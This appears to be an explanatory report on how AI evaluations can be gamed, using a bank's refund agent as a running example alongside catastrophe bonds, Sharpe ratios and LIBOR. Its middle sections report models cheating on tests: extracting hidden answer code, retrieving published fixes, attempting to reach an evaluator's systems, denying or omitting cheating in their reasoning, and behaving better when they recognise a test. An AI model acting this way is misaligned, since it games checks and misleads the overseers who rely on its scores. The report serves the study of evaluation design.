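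The benefit of secrecy also depends on what developers believe is being tested, which the evaluator can't observe. A large AI developer may have private tests for dangers that the bank has never considered, and may suspect that others test for them too. A small vendor may assume that the bank tests what banks usually test. Hiding the collection of tests then gives that vendor little reason to work on unusual skills, and it may even neglect something that the bank tests.

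In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, customers, investors, a regulator and 13 benchmarks. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three.

One of the three was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, and the simulated models were stronger at that, so their scores rose but customer satisfaction did not. This consistent pattern disappeared when the private tests kept the same weights as the public ones. Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses, not forecasts, but they are still a useful warning that a hidden test may measure a slightly different skill from the public test it replaces.

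### Pay that a vendor cannot predict

Economists have studied a different use of uncertainty, in which people know what might count but not how much. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they couldn't know which parts the exam would cover.

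In one model of incentive pay, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants balanced effort. If the employer publishes a simple pay formula, or even lets the worker choose from several, some workers will neglect the task they find harder. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random without telling the worker which.

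Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the bank pays its vendor $3,000 per point of improvement in accuracy and $1,000 per point in security, or the reverse. The vendor could gain 12 points in accuracy or 10 in security by spending its whole budget on one of them. If it works only on accuracy, it gets $36,000 or $12,000, an average of $24,000. If it improves both equally, by about 5.5 points each, it gets about $21,800 whichever way the coin lands. A cautious vendor may prefer the certain sum, but one that cares only about the average will still neglect security.

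A cautious vendor will want higher pay to accept the risk of the random formula. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough. The random formula can be better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or is very cautious and the employer can measure performance accurately.

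In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer is indifferent to risk and broadens its training only because it is unsure what the evaluator tests. The coin toss works on vendors that know exactly what the bank measures but would be seriously harmed by a bad result. It is therefore more likely to influence a small vendor with one large contract than an AI company whose reputation rests on dozens of scores.

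### Tests built from past failures

An evaluator can also renew a test by adding cases that the latest model got wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether models keep improving when people repeatedly collect such failures and developers train on the updated data.

If developers can get the error rate on any given dataset down to about ε, a majority vote of the three models produced over three rounds has an error rate of the order of ε², because the vote fails only where at least two of the models fail. If ε is 10%, that means roughly 1%, ignoring constants. Beyond three rounds, further progress isn't guaranteed, because as new failures enter the data, later models can fail on cases that earlier ones got right. A more complicated design with nine rounds in three groups improves the guarantee to the order of ε³.

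This too is a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues ran simulations with CIFAR-10 images and with SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing language understanding. In both, the average error levelled off above zero, even though zero error was possible. They studied whether the process produces better models, not whether developers game it. Their results also don't apply directly to LiveBench, which takes new questions from recent sources.

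Wrong or arbitrary labels make this worse by filling the collection of failures with cases that no model can reliably get right. Suppose 2% of the bank's requests are so ambiguous that the reviewers' decision is a coin toss. If the agent gets 4% of the clear requests wrong, the ambiguous ones make up about 20% of its failures. If it improves to 1%, they make up about half. A test built from these failures would increasingly measure luck, so the bank should clarify the policy before adding such cases. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary requests, because OpenAI's difficult prompts poorly predicted how often failures would occur.

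### The case against secrecy

Keeping a test secret hides its mistakes as well as its answers. If a tenth of the bank's hidden answers were wrong, a vendor with a low score couldn't tell whether its agent or the test was at fault.

Readers also have to trust a private test's owner. *IBIB* (2026), a private benchmark of AI systems for businesses, was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They ranked eleven systems from other companies, including competitors, without incorporating any response from those companies. They do disclose the conflict of interest and admit that a private set of tasks is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

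A test's owner can favour a client without meaning to. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI has had OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. The researchers simulated what could happen if the same experts wrote training data and judged the results, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts of two companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers.

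GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time and rated it 81 points above the other copy, while GPT-4o chose it 49.3% of the time and rated it 7 points below. The judges differed even though no one had leaked a question. The experiment used language models in place of human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings, but it is a good reason to ask who wrote a model's training data.

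When a test is hidden, the companies and people affected by a score have little chance to contest it. A vendor that loses a contract can't argue that its agent's answer was correct if it never learns which answer the bank rejected. A customer group that doesn't know what the test contains can't object that it ignores people with poor English.

### Alternatives to complete secrecy

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, propose a remedy that needs no secrecy. In their model, developers can pay for extra preparation to move up a ranking. The paper proves that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, where no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. If a little preparation would let a weaker model overtake a stronger one, the stronger model's developer has a reason to prepare more. Once the weaker model's developer gives up, the other can save money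 by stopping too, and the contest starts again.

If the evaluator first gives every model the same practice, then under fairly mild conditions, in the only equilibrium, no developer prepares specially for the test and the ranking reflects true quality. The shared practice uses up the easy gains, so further preparation gains too little to justify the effort. In one case study, after 3,000 training steps for every model, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. However, shared practice isn't an option for a vendor's commercial model, and it doesn't address skills that the benchmark leaves out.

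For other tests, Truong and colleagues' paper on private benchmarks recommends hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the American SAT exam, for example, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also favours being open about procedure without revealing live questions.

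This compromise conflicts with part of the argument in "Strategic Evaluation". If the bank publishes a complete list of the skills it tests, the vendor learns that security is not among them and stops preparing for it. A vague or misleading list would leave the vendor unsure what is tested, but would lose the trust that openness is supposed to create.

A better answer is a broad syllabus. The bank can announce that any part of its refund policy or security rules may be tested, and make this true by reserving a share of every test for new cases from complaints and fraud reports. An outside auditor can check the hidden answers. The bank can also let the vendor see and dispute the requests its agent failed, as long as the bank then replaces them. At a 92% success rate, it would replace 40 of the 500 requests after each round.

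## What does a score mean when the AI system exploits the test?

The bank stops the vendor from preparing for specific requests by replacing the ones it has shown the vendor. But the agent could still look up the answers during the test. Suppose the testers keep the reviewers' decisions in a folder on the test system, where the agent has file access because it needs to read the refund policy. If the agent opens the folder and copies the decisions, it can score 100% without working out a single refund, even if every request is new and secret.

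Developers who game a test usually do so before it starts. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, removed one company's agent from its leaderboard because the company had stored encrypted solutions in the agent. An agent can also find answers on the test system during the test, without any preparation by its developer, who may not know about it. Evaluators call this behaviour by the agent cheating or reward hacking.

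### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested the model on a suite of software tasks. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

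METR reports a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes people. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the model can run for that long. METR estimates the horizon H by fitting a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

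where t is the time people need and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is 50%. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimate depends heavily on the few long ones.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
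| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The highest is far above the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. The middle one lacks data for several informative long tasks because METR discarded those runs, and the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest has the narrowest interval, but it assumes that METR caught the cheating and that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly.

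The suite already had few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. It had also changed or removed tasks, some because they were easy to exploit, but some loopholes evidently remained.

Other weaknesses in the estimate matter much less than the treatment of cheating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that a large systematic error in those times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, switching from the first rule to the third multiplies the horizon by more than 20. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). These should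 ease the shortage of data, but long tasks can have loopholes too.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

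### What each scoring rule assumes

Suppose the bank's agent passes 460 of 500 requests, but the logs reveal that it opened the reviewers' folder in 40 of them. That leaves s = 420 honest passes, f = 40 honest failures and c = 40 passes with cheating. If q is the share of those last 40 that the agent would have got right honestly, its honest success rate is

(s + qc) / (s + f + c).

Counting cheating as failure assumes q is 0 and gives 84%. Counting it as success assumes q is 1 and gives 92%. Dropping the 40 cheating runs leaves 420 successes out of 460, or 91.3%, and assumes the agent would have done as well on those runs without cheating as it did on the rest. With a 90% threshold, the agent goes live if cheating runs are dropped or counted as successes, but not if they are counted as failures.

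An agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck has a low q, the share of its cheated runs that it could have solved without cheating, so dropping those runs overstates its ability. An agent may have a high q if it cheats because copying is quicker. An experiment at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, allows a rough estimate of q for one model. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro at its highest setting. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. Counting all of those runs as failures would leave a score of about 32%. But when Cursor removed the projects' history and blocked most internet access, the model still scored 73.0%. This implies a q of about three quarters, so the model had looked up many fixes that it could have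 produced by itself.

That estimate assumes the auditor's verdicts are correct, and the model may have remembered some fixes from training. The benchmark also has many faulty tasks. Still, for this model the strictest rule would have understated its ability far more than the most generous one overstated it. Cursor also published an unfavorable result for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0% under the same restrictions.

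The bank can avoid guessing q by moving the folder out of reach and running the test again. This is the best remedy when the loophole is easy to close, but closing it can also remove something the agent needs in real work. For example, a programmer may look things up on the web, so a test without web access measures a slightly different job.

### The AI Security Institute's count

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack. The study counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label doesn't imply that the model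 intended to deceive.

An AI monitor read the record of each run, including the model's reasoning where AISI had access to it. There were 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and all five models attempted to cheat in some of them. AISI's charts show rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

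In the most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though in some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also incomplete evidence. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports, from AISI's charts, that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether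 an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the published scores. It can't rule this out, because reviewers have no record of the exploits they miss.

### How much the instructions matter

A cheating rate belongs to a particular test as much as to a model. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents assignments that called for honest work, such as a writing test for a job interview, and planted clues to material that would help them cheat. Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. For four agents, the researchers also tried adding a short reminder to the prompt:

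| Reminder added | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The reminders nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Similarly, in *BAITBENCH*, an explicit rule about valid solutions cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8% but made no clear difference for the other six models.

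Smaller changes to the test setup can matter as much. One chess test included a sentence about beating the best chess programs, which no agent could do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues replaced it with a sentence about playing other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. Changing the harness raised Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate from 41.6% to 96.6%.

CheatBench deliberately makes cheating tempting, and some of its tasks leave no honest way to pass. In one, agents have to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number. The results therefore measure how readily an agent takes a shortcut under pressure and can't predict how often it will do so at work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff,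 which are closer to ordinary use, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. AISI's 12.6% for the same model comes from tasks about hacking and uses a different definition, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. AISI found no clear trend among the five models it tested and thinks training methods matter more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discovered fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. When Cursor restricted access, the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.1 points for Opus 4.8. But Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, had the lowest cheating rate in CheatBench. A more capable agent probably finds more opportunities to cheat, while its training affects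 whether it takes them.

### When a system recognises the test

A system can also distort a test without breaking any rule, by behaving better than it would with real users. Suppose the bank's agent gives a false explanation in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%,

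while customers get false explanations 5% of the time. Ten times as many test conversations would give a more precise estimate of 1.4%, which is still the wrong number.

Evaluators can't observe whether a model believes a situation is real, so they usually count how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more such signs than for the previous version. In the earlier card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with early access, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, that card cautions that the model may have noticed the tests just as often without mentioning it. A fall in the count is therefore weak evidence that a test has become more realistic.

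Agents that suspect a test don't always behave better. In CheatBench, the cheating rate was 74.6% in runs where the agent voiced a suspicion that someone was testing its honesty, and 62.3% in the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion causes cheating, since agents may voice it most often in the tasks with the most obvious bait. A better experiment would give the same task with and without the cues that make it look like a test. If behaviour changes, the bank can't apply the test result to live use. If it doesn't, the result is more credible, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

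METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, and it means that a low rate of observed misbehaviour isn't enough to show that a model behaves well. METR thinks that finding out whether a model has improved or learned to avoid detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

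### Setting the rules before the test

The bank needs to state in the prompt what the agent may do. It could allow the agent to read the refund policy and the customer's own account, and forbid it to open reviewers' decisions or other customers' files. The test then measures more fairly how well the agent decides refunds, because the agent has less reason to misread the task. But the live agent won't get a special reminder before each conversation, so the bank should also run the test with the exact instructions it will use in live service, and take the cheating rate from those runs.

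Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating, and they differ on this. Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an agent that tampers with the grading on Terminal-Bench or obtains the answer from outside scores zero, while one that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then does the work keeps its points. An AI judge reviews every passing run, and Artificial Analysis separately publishes the share of attempts that passed and then lost their score. AISI and CheatBench count unsuccessful attempts too. A failed search doesn't distort a score of ability, but it matters a great deal for a release decision, because an agent that tries to open another customer's file in a test may succeed in live service.

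The bank should choose the scoring rule before it sees the results, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can decide whether the agent passes. METR set a good example by using a standard rule and also publishing what the alternatives would have given. The bank would report 84% as the main result and 84% to 92% as the range. If the bottom of the range has to clear 90%, the agent doesn't go live until the bank has closed the loophole and repeated the test.

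The 84% figure is too high if the monitor missed any cheating. AISI checked its monitor against cases that people had already identified, and the bank can do the same. If the monitor catches 80% of known cases and correctly flags 40 runs, the agent probably cheated in about 50, so about ten are still counted as honest passes. Removing them lowers the bottom of the range to 82%. People should also read a sample of the unflagged runs, particularly passes on requests that the agent normally gets wrong.

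The bank should set a separate limit on the cheating rate, because a high refund score can't make up for cheating. Even with perfect detection, finding no cases in 500 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 conversations in every 10,000. If the agent could expose a customer's account in any of them, the bank should block its access to those files instead of relying on the test.

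## How can a measure match the risks that different stakeholders bear?

The bank has good reason to block the agent from other customers' files, because one exposed account can cost far more than a wrong fee. The refund score gives one point per request, so it doesn't reflect this difference or who would pay for a mistake. Insurers and investors also have to choose measures that determine large payments. Their experience is useful here because they have lost money when a measure matched the loss poorly or someone manipulated it.

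### What triggers a catastrophe bond

An insurer with many customers on one coast could go bankrupt after a single hurricane. A catastrophe bond lets it pass part of that risk to investors. The investors put up money, which a separate company keeps in safe securities, and the insurer (the "sponsor") pays them a yearly premium. If a specified disaster happens, the sponsor receives some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

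The contract needs a trigger, a rule that decides whether the disaster has happened and how much the sponsor receives. Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, describe four main types, and each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Trigger | What decides the payment | Counterpart for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | The bank's own losses from the agent's errors |
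| Modelled loss | A computer model's estimate of the losses | Independent error rates, weighted by the bank's mix of requests |
| Industry loss index | The losses of all insurers together | Error rates pooled across many banks |
| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as wind speed | A public benchmark score |

An indemnity trigger fits the sponsor's exposure best, but it creates moral hazard. The sponsor could exaggerate its losses or sell more policies in the area the bond covers. It may also become less careful about whom it insures and how it handles claims, as Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) points out. A parametric trigger relies on public measurements that the sponsor can't influence, and it pays faster. But the sponsor bears basis risk, because a storm can do great damage without reaching the required wind speed.

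Götze and Gürtler (2020), in *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, examined the accounts of US insurers that had sponsored indemnity bonds and found signs of moral hazard before disasters but not afterwards, so the main problem seems to be carelessness rather than exaggerated claims. Sponsors that kept a share of each loss had a stronger incentive to limit their losses. Indemnity is still the most common trigger, which suggests that many sponsors and investors find the moral hazard manageable.

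### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million parametric bond to protect Jamaica's government. It pays when a hurricane with a low enough central pressure crosses a marked area. Hurricane Beryl passed south of the island that July and caused about $200 million of damage, but the bond paid nothing. According to Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, the government would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

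Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb 'Black Swan' Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025) reports that the V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, complained that the narrow payout conditions of catastrophe bonds shielded investors without helping poorer people. Then in October 2025 Hurricane Melissa triggered one bond's full $150 million payout. An outside company checked the storm's pressure and path and confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank (2025). The money still covered only a small part of the damage, since insured losses alone were between $2.2 billion and $4.2 billion.

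Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. Jamaica bought the bond to cover losses expected about once in 42 years, but Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. Other arrangements gave the government access to enough money for its costs. This is a convincing defence of the trigger, but it doesn't address the V20's wider complaint that countries also need help with more common storms. Jamaica's next bond, described in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), has a 3.86% modelled chance of paying out in any year, or about once in 26 years.

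When a benchmark fails to predict a loss, the bank should ask whether the benchmark covered that kind of risk. If it tested only simple fee requests and missed a stolen account, the mistake was in relying on it for that risk, not in the benchmark itself.

### Why a benchmark is easier to manipulate than a storm

As with catastrophe bonds, payments can depend on the bank's own losses or on a public benchmark. Payments based on the bank's losses would fit its risks, but the bank would control the evidence and could blame the agent for mistakes made by bank staff. Everyone can check the same figure from a public benchmark, but its tasks may have little to do with the bank's losses.

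Ery and Koch propose a trigger between these extremes that combines public wind measurements with estimates of how easily buildings are damaged and, optionally, how much insured property is in each place. Both sides can repeat the calculation. The bank could do something similar with an independent test that reports results by type of request. Suppose an agent mishandles 2% of fee requests and 30% of disputed payments. A bank with nine fee requests for every disputed payment should expect errors in 4.8% of cases, while a bank with equal numbers should expect 16%. Each bank can calculate its rate without revealing its customers' conversations, and it can't change the underlying error rates.

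But the analogy fails because a developer can train a model on a benchmark's tasks, whereas no one can lower a hurricane's wind speed to keep it below a trigger. A public benchmark can therefore be easy to game as well as have basis risk. To get the protection of a parametric trigger, the bank needs a measurement that the vendor can't influence, not just one that is published.

The incentives differ too. Jamaica receives the same parametric payment however well it has protected its buildings, so it keeps the full benefit of any damage it prevents. A vendor that earns a bonus for a benchmark score gains nothing when the bank avoids a loss. Insurers can also compare a proposed trigger with decades of storm records, while an agent may run on a different model within months, so there may be little relevant history to test a measure against.

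### Inflating a Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio,

average return above cash / standard deviation of that return.

A high ratio is supposed to mean that the manager earned good returns without much risk. A manager can inflate it by taking on a risk that rarely shows up, for instance by selling other investors protection against a market crash. The fund collects a small payment every month and suffers a huge loss when the crash comes.

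Suppose a fund earns 0.5% a month more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 4%. Its yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.43. The manager adds a bet that earns another 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 49.5% in the other one. The bet earns nothing on average and lowers the fund's true Sharpe ratio to 0.27. But the fund has a 70% chance of going three years without the loss, and the ratio calculated from those years will typically be about 0.87, twice what it would be without the bet.

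A manager with no talent for picking investments can raise even the true Sharpe ratio by using options, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset's price. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which combinations of options produce the highest expected Sharpe ratio.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, a paper written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, offer a remedy. They show that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading is expensive, and they derive a measure that resists it. For monthly returns it can be written as

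score = [12 / (1 − ρ)] × ln(average of g^(1 − ρ)).

Here g is the fund's growth in a month relative to cash, so 1.005 means a gain of 0.5%, and ρ sets how heavily large losses count. With ρ = 3, the formula averages 1/g². An ordinary month contributes about 1, and a month that nearly halves the fund contributes about 3.9, which lowers the score sharply.

By itself, the manager's bet scores about 6% a year over three years without a crash and about −41% over three years with one. Its average score over all possible records is around −11%, compared with zero for cash. The manager may still get lucky and look good for three years, but can't expect to gain from the bet. This protection is weaker than the name "manipulation-proof" suggests, and it depends on the record eventually including the crash.

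A sound measure doesn't guarantee a sound pay scheme either. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can exploit any scheme designed to reward superior performance and capture a sizeable part of the fees meant for skilled managers. Delaying payments, reclaiming bonuses or imposing penalties doesn't prevent this. The bank should therefore be cautious about paying a vendor a large bonus after one good year.

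### LIBOR and cheap evidence

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Every day a panel of banks reported their rates, and an administrator removed the extremes and averaged the rest. Millions of loans and other contracts used the result. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate of $200 trillion for their total value. On that amount, a change of 0.01 percentage points would move $20 billion a year from one side of the contracts to the other.

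The banks that reported the rates also held such contracts. In one email, a trader told the colleague responsible for the report that he "would like setting to be as low as possible". During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to report low rates, because a high rate suggested that lenders didn't trust them. By February 2017 one US regulator alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and several other financial benchmarks.

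LIBOR was especially vulnerable because few banks were making the loans it described, while the contracts that depended on it were enormous. A bonus can create the same imbalance. If the bank pays its vendor $10,000 for each percentage point of customer satisfaction and only 50 customers answer the survey, each answer is worth $20,000 to the vendor, compared with $1,000 if 1,000 customers answer.

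Duffie and Dworczak study benchmarks based on real trades, which are harder to invent than a bank's report. Their administrator calculates

estimate = f(s₁)X₁ + f(s₂)X₂ + … + f(sₙ)Xₙ,

where X is the price of a trade, s is its size and f is the weight given to a trade of that size. Traders can profit from moving the estimate, but trading at an artificial price costs them money. The administrator wants the estimate to be as close as possible to the true price.

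The best rule gives very small trades almost no weight, because they are cheap to fake. The weight then rises with size but levels off, so that a trader with an exceptionally large interest in the result can't dominate it. Duffie and Dworczak also found that the most accurate rule usually allows some manipulation, because eliminating it would require weights that make poor use of the honest trades.

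If traders can secretly split a large trade into small ones, the best rule of this kind weights each trade in proportion to its size. Traders then gain nothing by splitting, because the pieces have the same total weight as the original. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies the only linear rule that withstands a certain form of collusion.

The bank can apply the same reasoning to evidence about its agent. A thumbs-up takes one click, so it should have little effect on the vendor's pay. An investigated fraud case is much harder to fake and should count for more, though the bank should limit how far one case can move the result. The bank should also count customers' problems instead of conversations, or the vendor could split one problem into three chats and report three successes. The model covers only trades and prices, so it doesn't give the right weights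 for this evidence.

### When the more accurate agent costs more

Suppose the bank is choosing between two agents. Agent A makes an error in 3% of cases, including severe errors in 0.5%. Agent B makes an error in 6% of cases, including severe errors in 0.05%. A small error, such as a wrong fee, costs $10. A severe one, such as letting a thief into a customer's account, costs $5,000. The expected loss per case is

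- Agent A: 2.5% × $10 + 0.5% × $5,000 = $25.25
- Agent B: 5.95% × $10 + 0.05% × $5,000 = about $3.10

Agent A is right more often, but over 10,000 cases it would cost the bank about $252,500, compared with $31,000 for B.

These figures depend on the $5,000, which the bank may find hard to estimate, but it doesn't need an exact number to choose an agent. The two agents cost the same when a severe error costs about $77, and B is cheaper at any higher figure. Managers who disagree about whether a stolen account costs $2,000 or $20,000 should still pick B.

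The ranking can change for someone who bears only some of the losses:

| Who pays | Agent A, per case | Agent B, per case | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, if it bears every loss | $25.25 | $3.10 | B |
| A vendor that pays only for small errors | $0.25 | $0.60 | A |
| A vendor that pays a tenth of every loss | $2.53 | $0.31 | B |

A vendor that pays only for small errors would rather supply Agent A, even if it knows about the severe ones. Capping the vendor's liability at any amount below $77 per error would have the same effect. If the vendor instead pays a fixed share of every loss, it will rank the agents as the bank does. This is the same idea as making a bond's sponsor keep part of each loss. The vendor will then have a reason to dispute or hide losses, so someone else has to keep the records.

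### Why severe errors need thousands of cases

The bank still has to find out how often severe errors happen. By the earlier formula for rare faults, it needs about 6,000 cases without a severe error to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

A 500-case test can still expose a bad agent. Agent A would complete it without a severe error only 8% of the time, compared with 78% for Agent B. But, as with the cheating rate, a result with no severe errors is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is higher than A's.

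The larger test is hard to pass. Agent B, whose rate is exactly 0.05%, would complete 6,000 cases without a severe error only once in 20 attempts. An agent would need a rate of about 0.012%, or one severe error in 8,600 cases, to have an even chance of passing. If one severe error occurs, the bank needs about 9,500 cases in total to support the same claim. It should decide in advance whether to allow this extension.

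The bank can test fewer cases if it knows where severe errors occur. If they occur only in disputed payments, which make up a tenth of requests, an overall rate of 0.05% means a rate of 0.5% among disputed payments. About 600 disputed payments handled without a severe error would then be enough. This holds only if the assumption is right, so the bank should also look for severe errors among ordinary fee requests. It can also limit the damage from errors, for example by delaying large transfers after the agent has changed a customer's phone number.

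### How insurers choose an AI metric

Some insurers already pay when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. Munich Re, a German reinsurance company, has sold this cover since 2018, now under the name aiSure. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, joined Munich Re in offering up to €15 million of cover, The Royal Gazette reported in March 2026 (*Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*).

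The insured metric comes from the promise that the AI provider makes to its customer. For example, the provider might promise that a fraud detector will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, or that a property valuation will be within 10% of the sale price. The insurer writes this threshold into the policy and decides whether to pay out by comparing the system's output with what actually happened, without using public benchmarks.

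The insurer needs the model's past predictions and outcomes before offering cover. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a review of how the provider built and monitors the model, followed by an estimate of how likely it is to underperform. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj, an AI research firm, that the guaranteed threshold depends on how the metric varies. Suppose a fraud detector's monthly catch rate averages 98.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and follows a bell curve. The detector will miss a 98% guarantee in about one month out of 21 but a 97.5% guarantee in only about one out of 2,300, so the higher guarantee costs much more to insure.

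Even a real outcome can be a poor measure of loss. If there are 980 frauds of $50 each and 20 of $5,000, a detector that misses only the 20 large ones still catches 98% of frauds. That meets the guarantee, but the bank loses two thirds of the money at risk. The bank could instead ask for a guarantee on the share of fraudulent money caught, though that share would vary more from month to month and the guarantee would cost more to insure.

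Insurers also have a reason to prefer risks they can measure easily. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* suggests making discrimination insurable by setting a threshold on a fairness metric. This lets the insurer price the risk, but a person the system treats unfairly may belong to a group the metric doesn't cover.

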